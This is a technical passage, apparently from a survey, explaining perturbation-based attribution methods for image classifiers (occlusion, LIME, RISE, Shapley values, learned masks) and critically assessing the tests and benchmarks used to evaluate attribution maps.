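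## Attribution by hiding parts of the image

Another way to find out whether a classifier relied on the water around a boat is to cover the water and run the classifier again. Most methods that do this are black-box, meaning they need no access to the network's internals, so they also work on transformers that rollout and AttnLRP cannot handle. They measure how much the score actually changes when part of the image is hidden, while a gradient only describes the effect of a tiny change to the image. Their main drawbacks are that they need many runs and that they feed the model altered pictures unlike those in its training data.

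### Sliding a window across the picture

Zeiler and Fergus introduced sliding occlusion in 2014. A grey or black square moves across the picture in small steps, and at each stop the software records how far the score falls:

φ(R) = f(x) − f(x with R hidden)

Here R is the region under the square. A pixel's score is the average drop over all positions of the square that cover it. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used a 64 by 64 pixel square that moved 8 pixels at a time. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, that makes 21 positions in each direction, or 441 runs of the model.

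The size of the square limits what the map can show. A small square leaves most of a hull visible, so the classifier may still recognise the boat. A square large enough to cover the hull also covers some of the water, so the map can't show whether hiding the hull or the water lowered the score.

Altering part of an image can also raise the model's score for a class. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) altered a box around the back bumper of a truck, and the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850. Another attribution method had highlighted the bumper as evidence for "truck", so they treat the increase as evidence against that method's map.

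### When either of two regions is enough

Suppose a model gives a score of 1 if the bow or the sail of a boat is visible, and 0 if neither is. With the bow hidden, the sail keeps the score at 1, so the bow's attribution is 0. The sail gets 0 for the same reason. The occlusion map is blank, although the whole score depends on these two regions, because hiding one region at a time only tests whether the score changes while the rest of the image stays visible.

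Real classifiers can recognise an object from any one of several regions of a picture. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided ImageNet pictures into 49 patches and searched for minimal groups of patches that kept at least 90 per cent of a convolutional classifier's confidence when everything else was hidden. For 80 per cent of the pictures, ten patches or fewer were enough. In one photograph of a goldfinch, the classifier confidently identified the bird from each of three different regions. The paper's figures conflict on how common such cases are. For the widest search, one table gives an average of 1.87 non-overlapping groups per picture, but another reports a single group for 79 per cent of pictures and two or more for about 18 per cent, which implies an average near 1.2.

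### LIME

To detect redundant evidence, a method has to hide several regions at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which first divides the picture into superpixels, or connected patches of similar pixels. It then creates many versions of the picture with random superpixels greyed out, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model g to the scores:

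minimise Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², where g(z′) = w₀ + Σⱼ wⱼz′ⱼ

Here, z is an altered picture and z′ is a list with a 1 for each visible superpixel and a 0 for each hidden one. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between z and the original picture x grows. The coefficient wⱼ is the attribution of superpixel j, and w₀ is a constant that software usually includes. To keep the explanation short, LIME gives coefficients to only a few superpixels, ten in Ribeiro and colleagues' image example.

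If the boat's four versions have equal weight, the best linear fit is 0.25 + 0.5 × bow + 0.5 × sail, so both regions now get credit. The fit predicts 1.25 for the intact picture and is wrong by 0.25 on every version, because a sum can't express "either one is enough". Ribeiro and colleagues point out that users can be shown how well the linear model fits, which would reveal the problem here.

The result also depends on the width σ. If σ is so small that the version with both regions hidden gets almost no weight, both coefficients shrink towards 0, because the other three versions all have a score of 1. LIME then gives the same blank map as occlusion.

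Ribeiro and colleagues also describe a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". No list of visible and hidden superpixels can explain this model, because the sepia tone covers the whole picture. This is an extreme case of redundant evidence, in which almost any part of the picture would be enough to produce the label.

### RISE

RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues propose, also hides many regions at once, but it doesn't fit a model to the results. It multiplies the picture by N random masks and adds up the masks, each weighted by the score that the model gives to the masked picture:

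S(λ) = 1 / (N · E[M]) × Σᵢ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(λ)

Mᵢ(λ) is 1 if mask i leaves pixel λ visible and 0 if it turns the pixel black. ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and E[M] is the average visibility of a pixel. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that the result estimates the model's average output when pixel λ is visible.

To make a random mask, RISE draws a grid of 7 by 7 cells and leaves each cell open with a probability of one half. It then enlarges the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the picture and crops it at a random position. The smooth enlargement gives some pixels values between 0 and 1, which dims them instead of hiding them. Random masks made of single pixels would not work well, because there are 2^50,176 of them for a standard picture and scattered black pixels can change a network's output erratically.

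Petsiuk and colleagues give an example in which ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and they suggest that black sheep were rare in the training data. The method works for any single output, including the probability of the next word in a caption.

For the boat, RISE gives both the bow and the sail a score of 1, since the model's output is 1 when either is visible. It gives every patch of empty sky 0.75, because three quarters of the masks leave the bow or the sail visible. A RISE score is therefore meaningful only relative to the rest of the map. Sampling the masks adds noise to this comparison. The gap between sky and boat is 0.25, and the standard error of the sky's score would be about 0.1 with 100 masks and about 0.015 with 4,000. In real pictures the gaps are often smaller, and Petsiuk and colleagues still found noisy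 maps with thousands of masks, especially for objects of varying sizes.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. For attribution, the players are parts of the input, such as image regions, joints or video frames, and the winnings are the model's score. All parts start hidden and become visible one after another. Each part gets the change in the score at the moment it appears, averaged over every possible order:

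φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of parts that don't include part i, n is the number of parts, and f(S) is the score with only the parts in S visible. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

The boat's bow and sail can be revealed in two orders. In either order, the part that appears first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each part's average contribution, its Shapley value, is 0.5. Shapley values add up to the difference between the score with everything visible and the score with everything hidden, which is the completeness property of Integrated Gradients.

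An exact calculation needs the score for every set of visible regions, and 49 regions have about 560 trillion sets. The usual approximation reveals the regions one by one in random orders and averages the change in score when each region appears. A hundred orders take about 4,800 runs. The attributions add up correctly after any number of orders, but each has a sampling error. For the bow, every order gives either 0 or 1, so the standard error after 100 orders is 0.05. Lundberg and Lee showed in 2017 that LIME's regression can also produce Shapley values if the weights π depend in a particular way on the number of visible regions and the fit is required to be exact for the full and the empty picture.

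An equal split does not show whether the evidence is redundant. A second model might give a score of 1 only if the bow and the sail are both visible. Each part again has a Shapley value of 0.5.

| Method | Either region is enough | Both regions are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding one region at a time | 0 each | 1 each |
| LIME with equal weights | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| RISE | 1 each, sky 0.75 | 0.5 each, sky 0.25 |
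| Shapley value | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |

With RISE, the gap between the boat and the sky is 0.25 for both models, so the two maps look identical once software stretches the colours to fill the scale. Occlusion distinguishes the models but misses the redundant evidence entirely. The effect of covering the bow depends on which model is used, and a map with one averaged score per region can't show which it is. Shitole and colleagues therefore show several sufficient regions for each picture, along with the classifier's confidence as patches are removed from them.

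### Learned masks

Fong and Vedaldi search for one good mask instead of averaging over many random ones. Their mask m gives each pixel a value between 1 (fully visible) and 0 (fully hidden). In the deletion version, the software looks for the mask that minimises

λ Σᵤ (1 − mᵤ) + f(Φ(x, m))

where Φ(x, m) is the masked picture, u runs over the pixels, and λ sets the price of hiding a pixel. The result is a small region whose removal destroys the score. The preservation version looks for a small region that is enough to keep the score high. Both use gradient descent, usually with 300 steps, so they require access to the model's gradients.

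The deletion and preservation versions give different answers for the boat. If hiding either region adds a penalty of 0.1, the deletion objective is 1 with nothing hidden, 1.1 with one region hidden and 0.2 with both hidden, so the best mask hides both. The preservation version keeps only the bow or only the sail, and its objective doesn't determine which. The deletion search also can't find the best mask if it starts from the intact picture, because hiding a little of one region adds to the penalty without lowering the score. Fong and Vedaldi start from a central circle just large enough to remove 99 per cent of the score, which avoids the problem whenever the circle covers both regions.

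The weight λ is hard to choose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a later method, Extremal Perturbations, that fixes the area of the mask instead. In the boat example, a deletion mask large enough to cover only one region would never lower the score, so a user would need to try several mask sizes.

### What replaces the hidden part

All of these methods must replace the hidden pixels with something, and the replacement can itself change the prediction. Black and grey are the simplest choices, but a plain patch has edges and a shape. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may label a picture "balloon" if the visible part happens to be an oval on a plain canvas. Black also hides nothing where the picture is already black, and Integrated Gradients has the same problem when it uses a black baseline.

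Learned masks are especially prone to this problem because the search can select any change that lowers the score. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's tests, the mask had swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it left a pole visible but added sharp marks to the sky. Both masks lowered the score by causing errors in the network, so they give little information about how it recognises cups or poles in ordinary photographs. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi use a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells, penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring cells, and shift the picture by a few pixels during the search. They also prefer blur to plain colours and random noise because blur creates fewer sharp contrasts.

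However, blur can leave too much information. Petsiuk and colleagues found that a good classifier often compensates for a small blurred region by using its surroundings and the coarse shapes that remain. The region may then receive a low importance score even if the classifier relied on it in the original image.

In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) removed pixels from ImageNet pictures in the order given by Grad-CAM and tracked a vision transformer's probability for the class it had predicted. Although the maps and the model stayed the same, the probability averaged over the whole removal was 0.25 when the pixels were replaced with black, 0.28 with the dataset's average colour and 0.32 with blur.

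Generative models can fill the hidden region with realistic content, which avoids strange edges. But a generator will probably paint water around a ship's hull. If it does, the score of a classifier that relies on water will hardly change, and the map will wrongly mark the water as unimportant. The explanation also depends on a second model's estimate of what is likely. Vision transformers can process an incomplete set of tokens, so a method called TIS leaves out patches altogether. However, a classifier trained only on complete images may react to the gaps.

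Any replacement for the hidden part of an image can itself affect the model's score. If hiding a truck's bumper raises the score for "truck", the bumper may have counted against that class, or the altered box may have added something truck-like. Repeating the test with other replacements would help to decide between the two, since an effect that appears with black, grey and blur is less likely to come from any one of them.

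### Cost

The number of model runs depends on the settings, so the figures below are examples.

| Method | Model runs per map | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding occlusion | 441 | Square of 64 pixels, steps of 8 |
| LIME | 1,000 | Used by Petsiuk and colleagues |
| RISE | 4,000 or 8,000 | VGG16 or ResNet-50 |
| Learned mask | 300, each with a backward pass | Used by Fong and Vedaldi |
| Sampled Shapley values | About 4,800 | 100 orders of 49 regions |

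The time an explanation takes doesn't depend only on the number of model runs. RISE draws its masks in advance, so a graphics processor can handle many masked pictures at once, while each step in learning a mask depends on the one before. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, RISE took 0.67 seconds per map, LIME 1.49 seconds and occlusion 11 seconds. The benchmark paper doesn't give the number of masks or the step size, so the time per run can't be calculated. Hardware and software have also improved since 2016, when Ribeiro and colleagues needed around ten minutes to explain one prediction of an image classifier.

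### Explainers trained to produce a map in one pass

If a user needs many maps, training a second network to produce them directly can be worthwhile. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) described a network that predicts a mask in a single forward pass, instead of the hundreds that a search requires. A recent example is AHA, which Schinagl and colleagues present in *Learn to Rank*. Its explainer takes a picture and a class and returns a score for every pixel.

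During training, the explainer's map ranks the regions of the picture. The software then removes the regions in that order, or adds them to a blank picture, and runs the classifier at 16 stages. The explainer learns to minimise

L = deletion − insertion

where deletion is the average probability of the class as the top regions disappear, and insertion is the average as they appear. An ordinary ranking has no useful gradient, because a small change in a score usually leaves the order as it was. AHA therefore uses a soft ranking that hides regions partially. It ranks regions instead of single pixels, partly to stop the explainer from exploiting the kind of artefacts that Fong and Vedaldi found.

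For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, AHA takes 0.016 seconds per map, about as long as Grad-CAM. Three other methods that alter the input take between 0.86 and 13.6 seconds. The comparison does not include RISE, LIME or sampled Shapley values. Training AHA's explainer takes about 4.5 hours on four graphics processors and must be repeated for each new classifier. Schinagl and colleagues calculate that, with training included, AHA saves time after about 1,200 maps compared with the slowest of the three methods and after about 19,000 compared with the fastest. Both numbers would be roughly four times higher if the calculation counted the training time of each processor separately.

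Schinagl and colleagues evaluate AHA by deletion and insertion, the same scores they trained it on, apart from the soft ranking. They tested it on new images, so good results show that the explainer learned something general about how to score well. But these results are not independent evidence that its maps are faithful, and using these scores gives AHA an advantage over methods that do not optimise them. Even so, TIS had a better insertion score (0.638 against 0.611), while AHA was slightly better on deletion (0.138 against 0.142, where lower is better).

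Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores are only proxies, and add other tests. AHA came first of four methods on a test that fills the gaps from the surrounding pixels. It came second on a test that also takes the size of the attributions into account, behind MDA, which optimises deletion and insertion separately for each picture. Both tests still remove or add pixels in the order given by the map, so they are similar to the training objective. AHA also came close to MDA in matching the outlines of objects, but that measures plausibility.

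Two further results suggest that the maps depend heavily on what classifiers have in common. When an explainer trained for ViT-B/32 was applied to a different transformer, ViT-B/16, its insertion score was 0.650 higher than its deletion score. The difference was only 0.624 for MDA, even though MDA had optimised its maps on ViT-B/16 itself. A method can therefore score well without querying the model it is meant to explain.

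For the other result, Schinagl and colleagues planted a shortcut by retraining ViT-B/16 with a small white circle in every training picture of sunglasses. The retrained classifier recognised all sunglasses pictures with a circle. The explainer, trained on the original classifier, did not highlight the circle but the usual features of the class. In one-pass use, the explainer receives only the picture and the class, so changing the classifier does not change its map. The circle appeared in the map only when they adjusted the explainer on the picture itself, using gradients from the retrained classifier. On the standard ViT-B/16, three such steps raise the time per map from 0.016 to 0.547 seconds.

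## Testing attribution maps without human participants

A map that stays the same when the classifier changes can't explain that classifier. AHA's one-pass maps have this fault by design, but methods that use the network's own gradients can have it too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a test for it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Researchers now use several other kinds of automatic test, and a method that does well on one can do badly on another.

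### Randomising the model's weights

Adebayo and colleagues compute a map for a trained network, replace the learned weights with random numbers, and compute the map again for the same picture. A network with random weights can't recognise objects, so the map should change if it depends on what the network learned. In the cascading version of the test, they randomise the layer nearest the output first and then work down until no learned weights remain. In another version, they randomise only one layer at a time. They compare the maps using two measures of visual similarity and Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

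The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which alters the plain gradient by setting negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's map by the Guided Backpropagation map, failed in the same way. Both methods' maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. Someone judging by eye might well prefer these crisp outlines to the speckle of a plain gradient.

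Maps from Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient still showed the shape of the bird after several blocks of the network were randomised. Their correlation with the original maps stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, but dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random when signs were included. Both methods multiply by pixel values, so part of what a viewer recognises in their maps is the photograph itself. Suppose four pixels have values 0, 0, 1 and 5. If the trained gradients are 2, −1, 3 and 1, Input×Gradient gives 0, 0, 3 and 5. If random weights produce gradients of 1, 2, −2 and −1, it gives 0, 0, −2 and −5. The two maps put the pixels in the same order if signs are ignored, but their signed correlation is −1 for these weights and averages zero over many random draws.

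Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the training examples. Accuracy on new pictures was no better than chance. For a handwritten digit, Guided Backpropagation still assigned positive scores to most of the digit, as if the network had learned its shape.

Failing the test is strong evidence against a method, but passing it proves little. A program that scrambled the weights into an arbitrary number for each pixel would pass, because its maps would change with the weights, but they would explain nothing. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) is therefore wrong to conclude that its own maps show what the model sees because they changed a good deal under randomisation. The test also does not rank the methods that pass, and every method compared in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*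 (2021) passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that random weights may make a network's output less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. A map could then change because of the noise, and the amount of change depends on how the researchers draw the random weights.

### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion score, which AHA's explainer learns to minimise, averages the class score as the highest-scored parts of a picture disappear. This average is the area under the curve:

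deletion = 1/(K + 1) × Σₖ f(x with the top k parts hidden), for k from 0 to K

Insertion adds the parts to a blank picture in the same order and averages the score over the steps. Insertion and deletion can disagree, for example on the model from the previous section that needs either the bow or the sail of a boat.

| Ranking of four regions | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
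|---|---|---|
| Bow, sail, sky, water | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Bow, sky, water, sail | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sky, water, bow, sail | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Insertion gives a perfect result to a map that ranks the sail below the sky, since the bow alone is enough to raise the model's score. Deletion penalizes that mistake, but it gives the same result to a map that makes the worse mistake of ranking both the bow and the sail last. Both tests use only the order of the regions, not the size of their values. A map that gives the hull 10 and the water 9 does as well as one that gives the hull 10 and the water 0.1, provided the order stays the same.

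Papers also use the word "deletion" for opposite procedures. In DAVE's evaluation, Wróbel and colleagues remove the least important pixels first, so a good map keeps the score high for longer. Su and Luo remove 196 patches in both orders and define faithfulness as the area for least-important-first minus the area for most-important-first. On ImageNet, BiCAM had a faithfulness of 0.382, against 0.369 for AGCAM, an earlier method that combines attention with gradients. BiCAM's lead came entirely from removing the least important patches first, where its area was 0.548 against AGCAM's 0.530. With the most important patches removed first, where lower is better, AGCAM did slightly better, with 0.161 against BiCAM's 0.165.

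Faithfulness Correlation, another common measure, hides random sets of pixels instead of following the map's order:

FC = correlation over random sets S of ( Σᵢ∈S φᵢ ) and ( f(x) − f(x with S hidden) )

Here φᵢ is the attribution of pixel i. If the map is right, hiding a set of pixels with a large total attribution should lower the model's score more than hiding a set with a small one. Unlike deletion and insertion, this measure takes account of the size of the attributions. It assumes that the effects of hiding pixels roughly add up, which is false when the model can recognize a boat from either the bow or the sail alone.

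All these tests run the model on damaged pictures, so, as with occlusion, a score may fall only because the model handles such pictures poorly.

### Retraining after removal

One reply to this objection is to train a new network on the damaged pictures, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this test, called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). The researchers compute a map for every picture in the training and test sets and replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with a constant value. They then train a fresh network on the altered pictures and measure its accuracy. They repeat this five times for each method and each share of pixels, because training runs vary. A large fall in accuracy means the removed pixels carried information the new network could not recover.

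On artificial data where the researchers knew which inputs were informative, ROAR behaved as intended. When they removed the uninformative inputs first, accuracy stayed level until 75 per cent of the inputs were gone and they began removing the informative ones. On real pictures, the computation required is a serious obstacle. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight methods at five levels with three runs each, a total of 120 training runs. It therefore used CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures in ten classes, and left out ImageNet.

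Integrated Gradients did badly there, even though it satisfies completeness and sensitivity. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result, also on CIFAR-10, where accuracy with Integrated Gradients did not drop until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed. This is weaker evidence against Integrated Gradients than it appears, because the method tends to mark scattered pixels, and a network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours. Grad-CAM marks compact blobs, so removing a blob removes the neighbours too.

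An experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* supports this suspicion. The paper's method, InputIBA, did slightly worse than Grad-CAM at first, but about equally well once the researchers smoothed its maps. Smoothing adds no information about the classifier, so it can't have made the maps more faithful. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD, a related test that avoids retraining.

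A deeper problem is that ROAR measures the accuracy of newly trained networks instead of testing the original model. *GANMEX* (2020) observes that ROAR's results therefore reflect how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. Suppose the Fisher vector classifier's maps correctly mark the water, and a researcher removes the water from every boat picture. The new classifier can learn to recognise hulls instead, and its accuracy may hardly fall. ROAR would then score the maps poorly even though they are faithful to the original classifier. The 2018 paper acknowledges a related case, in which several inputs carry the same information and accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

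### The Pointing Game and its floor

Localisation tests compare a map with the position of the object. In the Pointing Game, a map scores a hit if its highest-valued pixel lies inside the box around the object, and a method's score is its share of hits. The test is quick and doesn't require altering the images. However, it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. If a model recognises a boat by the water around it, a map that correctly highlights the water would count as a miss.

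Random pointing also scores high on this measure. Its expected score is the average share of the picture that the boxes cover. For two pictures whose boxes cover 40 and 78 per cent, that is (0.40 + 0.78)/2 = 0.59. The average is also 0.59 in the August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, equivalent to a box with about 77 per cent of the picture's width and height. A trial with random points on that benchmark scored 0.61, so a score of 0.65 is barely better than chance.

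Objects in ImageNet photographs also tend to be near the centre, which makes the test even easier. In their HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues included a fixed blob in the middle of the picture as a control. The blob does not depend on the image or the model, yet it scored at the top of the range in the Pointing Game and beat every real method on average precision and on overlap with the object.

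The dense-mask version, called the Energy-Based Pointing Game, uses the exact outline of the object and the whole map:

EBPG = Σ (attribution inside the outline) / Σ (attribution in the whole picture)

A uniform map's score equals the average share of the picture that the objects fill, which is 0.18 in the benchmark. This lower baseline leaves more room to distinguish between maps. Wróbel and colleagues also report energy scores of around 80 per cent for DAVE. They count attribution inside the box, so their numbers are not comparable with those for exact outlines.

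### Sensitivity to small changes

If two pictures look the same and the model gives them nearly the same score, a user would expect nearly the same map. Max-Sensitivity measures the worst departure from this:

MS = max over small δ of ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖

Here δ is a slight change to the picture, Φ is the attribution method, and lower values mean steadier maps. Software can't try every δ, so it samples a few. The August 2026 benchmark sampled three per picture, which may miss the worst case.

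A method that returned the same map for every picture would get a perfect score of zero. Attention rollout came close to this in the benchmark, with the best score on the transformer ViT-B/16, 0.09. Its maps were almost flat, and their peaks fell on the object little more often than random points would. An edge detector would probably score well too. Instability can also be correct, because a tiny change to a picture sometimes changes what the model relies on, and a faithful map should then change too.

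Averages of this measure can mislead. Grad-CAM++ scored 17.2 on ViT-B/16 and 0.19 on ResNet-50. In a second run on 100 pictures, its median on ViT-B/16 was 2.0, but one picture reached 523. Plain Grad-CAM scored 1.94 on ViT-B/16 in the main run and 0.27 in the second, which used a different implementation and read the map from a slightly different place in the network. This sevenfold difference is larger than many of the gaps between methods.

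### Pictures with known answers

Synthetic data can provide a reference closer to a correct answer. Arras, Osman and Samek built CLEVR-XAI, published in 2022, from computer-generated scenes of simple solid shapes. Each scene comes with a question, such as what colour the small cube is. Because software draws the scenes, it can also record which pixels belong to the objects relevant to the question. The test measures how much of a map's attribution falls on those pixels. This gives it a better-founded target than other localisation tests, but it still assumes that the model uses the right objects to answer. If the cube were the same colour as most shapes in the training scenes, a model could sometimes guess correctly without using the cube's pixels.

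FunnyBirds, which Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth introduced in 2023, avoids that assumption by testing the model directly. Its artificial birds consist of separate parts, such as beaks, wings and feet. To find out how much a classifier relies on the beak, the software redraws the bird without one, leaving no grey patch or blurred area, and runs the classifier on the new picture. The researchers can then compare the change in the score with the beak's attribution. This works much like the planted white circle that exposed AHA's one-pass maps, except that every part of every bird can serve as a test.

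Synthetic test images are less realistic than photographs. A method that correctly ranks five or so parts of a cartoon bird may still fail on a photograph where fur, shadow and background all contribute to the model's decision. The tests also cover few types of model. According to the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, CLEVR-XAI covers only convolutional networks. FunnyBirds adds the original type of vision transformer, but neither includes the newer designs on which Grad-CAM and rollout have problems.

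### The August 2026 benchmark

*Does Explainability Transfer?*, a benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, tests whether attribution methods that do well on one kind of network also do well on others. It applies 13 methods to eight backbones: the convolutional network ResNet-50, the original vision transformer ViT-B/16, and six newer designs. The paper reports using 1,000 pictures from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object outlines. Each map explains the class the network predicted. Before scoring a map, the software takes the absolute value of every attribution, so evidence against a class counts the same as evidence for it, and rescales the map to run from 0 to 1.

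The table compares Grad-CAM with VarGrad, a relative of SmoothGrad that takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average.

| Backbone | Grad-CAM, box | Grad-CAM, outline | VarGrad, box | VarGrad, outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
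| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

Grad-CAM's Pointing Game score falls from 0.98 on ResNet-50 to 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, below the random baseline of about 0.6. On three other backbones it scores a perfect 1.00, but only 0.51 to 0.60 when the test uses exact outlines. No outline score in the benchmark exceeds 0.60, so even the best maps place at least 40 per cent of their attribution outside the object. The benchmark includes outline scores for only six of its 13 methods, all based on gradients or feature maps. Methods without outline scores, such as LIME and RISE, might do better or worse.

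The paper concludes that Grad-CAM's lead under the box test is largely an artefact, because VarGrad ties or beats it on five of the eight backbones when the test uses outlines. But VarGrad already ties or beats Grad-CAM on four backbones under the box test. The only difference is MobileViT, where Grad-CAM leads with boxes and the two methods tie with outlines. Exact outlines lower the scores considerably but change little about how these two methods compare.

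#### How far rankings carry over

To measure how similar the methods' rankings are across backbones, the researchers ranked the 11 methods that run on every backbone by Pointing Game score, then computed the rank correlation for each pair of backbones. The average correlation is 0.35, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.21 to 0.48. Identical rankings would give 1, and shuffled rankings give about 0.

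That average mixes correlations within and between two groups of backbones. In the published scores, the correlation averages 0.63 among the six backbones other than the EfficientViTs, is 0.67 between the two EfficientViTs, and averages about zero between the groups. Most of this gap comes from Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, which are near the top in most of the first group and at the bottom in the second. Without those two methods, the correlation between the groups rises to about 0.5. The data therefore support the conclusion that localisation rankings transfer moderately well, except that methods built on the final feature map fail on the EfficientViTs, a family of linear-attention networks. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that rankings do not transfer.

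The comparison of running times needs a similar qualification. The paper finds that slow methods such as occlusion bring little gain in "fidelity" over fast ones, but it measures fidelity there with the Pointing Game, which checks the map against a box around the object. Occlusion records how the score changes when part of the picture is hidden, and checking the map against a box can't test whether it recorded this correctly.

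#### Why Faithfulness Correlation found nothing

The average Faithfulness Correlation lies between −0.072 and +0.085 for every combination of method and backbone. A statistical test found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57). The HiLRP paper by Nishankar and colleagues reports the same result, but this is not independent confirmation, because all four of its authors also wrote the benchmark and the two papers report the same range of values to three decimal places.

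HiLRP explains the result by the robustness of modern networks, whose predictions hardly change when a test hides an important region. Su and Luo's results make this doubtful, because on the transformer ViT-B/16 it clearly mattered which patches were hidden. Their average fell to about 0.17 when they removed the most important patches first, compared with 0.55 when they removed the least important first.

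The settings offer a simpler explanation. Each run changes only 224 of the picture's 50,176 pixels, less than half a per cent, and each correlation comes from only 20 runs. For 20 pairs of unrelated numbers, the correlation varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1/√19, or about 0.23. The researchers measured a spread of 0.22 to 0.25 from picture to picture, almost exactly what they would expect if the maps were unrelated to the changes in score. Larger sets of pixels and more runs might well separate the methods, so the benchmark restricts its conclusion to these settings. HiLRP states the conclusion more broadly.

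Another measure, Faithfulness Estimate, hides 448 pixels at a time and compares the attribution at each step with the change in the model's output. Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S. The differences between methods were not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055). With only eight backbones tested, it remains unclear whether the methods differ on this measure.

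#### Limits

The benchmark used a single random seed, which matters most for methods and measures that draw random samples. The networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so a difference between two designs may partly be a difference in size. The researchers acknowledge this and claim only the direction of each failure. Their statistical comparison can separate only the best methods from the worst, because two methods must differ by more than five places in an average ranking of 11 to be told apart.

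The number of pictures is also uncertain. The benchmark reports using 1,000, but HiLRP reports 100 for its full grid and gives the same Pointing Game scores for nearly every method. In the benchmark, all 33 scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT and EfficientViT-B1 are multiples of 0.02. Scores from 50 pictures would always be multiples of 0.02, but only about half the scores from 1,000 pictures would be. The Faithfulness Correlation averages typically lie about 0.03 from zero, which is also what chance would produce with 50 pictures. With 1,000, they would lie within about 0.007. Parts of the grid therefore seem to be based on fewer pictures than the benchmark states. Grad-CAM's drop on EfficientViT-B2 is far too large to be due to chance, but with 100 pictures the 0.55 score would have a standard error of 0.05, which is too large to say confidently that the score is below the floor.

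### Why new methods usually win

Papers that propose a method usually rank it first. DAVE leads in seven of Wróbel and colleagues' eight localisation comparisons on standard transformers. BiCAM has the best overall faithfulness score on all three of Su and Luo's datasets, and HiLRP has the highest average Pointing Game score in its own paper. This can happen without bad faith, because researchers know their own method's settings best, often run the others with default settings, and choose the tests.

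The choice of test can determine which method scores best. The HiLRP paper rejects Faithfulness Correlation and judges methods partly by conservation, a property HiLRP was designed to have. Its other criterion, agreement with sampled Shapley values for segments of the picture, is fairer because HiLRP doesn't compute those values. On that measure, HiLRP and Grad-CAM are statistically tied on Swin (0.53 and 0.52) and PVT (0.53 and 0.45), and HiLRP is clearly ahead only on EfficientViT (0.42 and 0.08). The comparison uses 50 pictures, and the Shapley values depend on what replaces the hidden segments.

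Even the order of two old methods can reverse between papers. On ViT-B/16, SmoothGrad beats Integrated Gradients by 0.85 to 0.64 in the benchmark's Pointing Game, while Integrated Gradients scores higher on both localisation measures in the DAVE paper. The Pointing Game score is based on a map's highest pixel, whereas at least one of DAVE's scores adds up the attribution over a region. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on which of these matters for the task.

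### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some limits follow from mathematics, whatever the test. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues consider users who infer from an attribution how the model would respond to a change in the input. For example, a user might try to infer whether raising a feature would raise the score, or whether the score depends on that feature at all near a given example.

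The theorems cover methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline, or from the average over several baselines. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method based on Shapley values.

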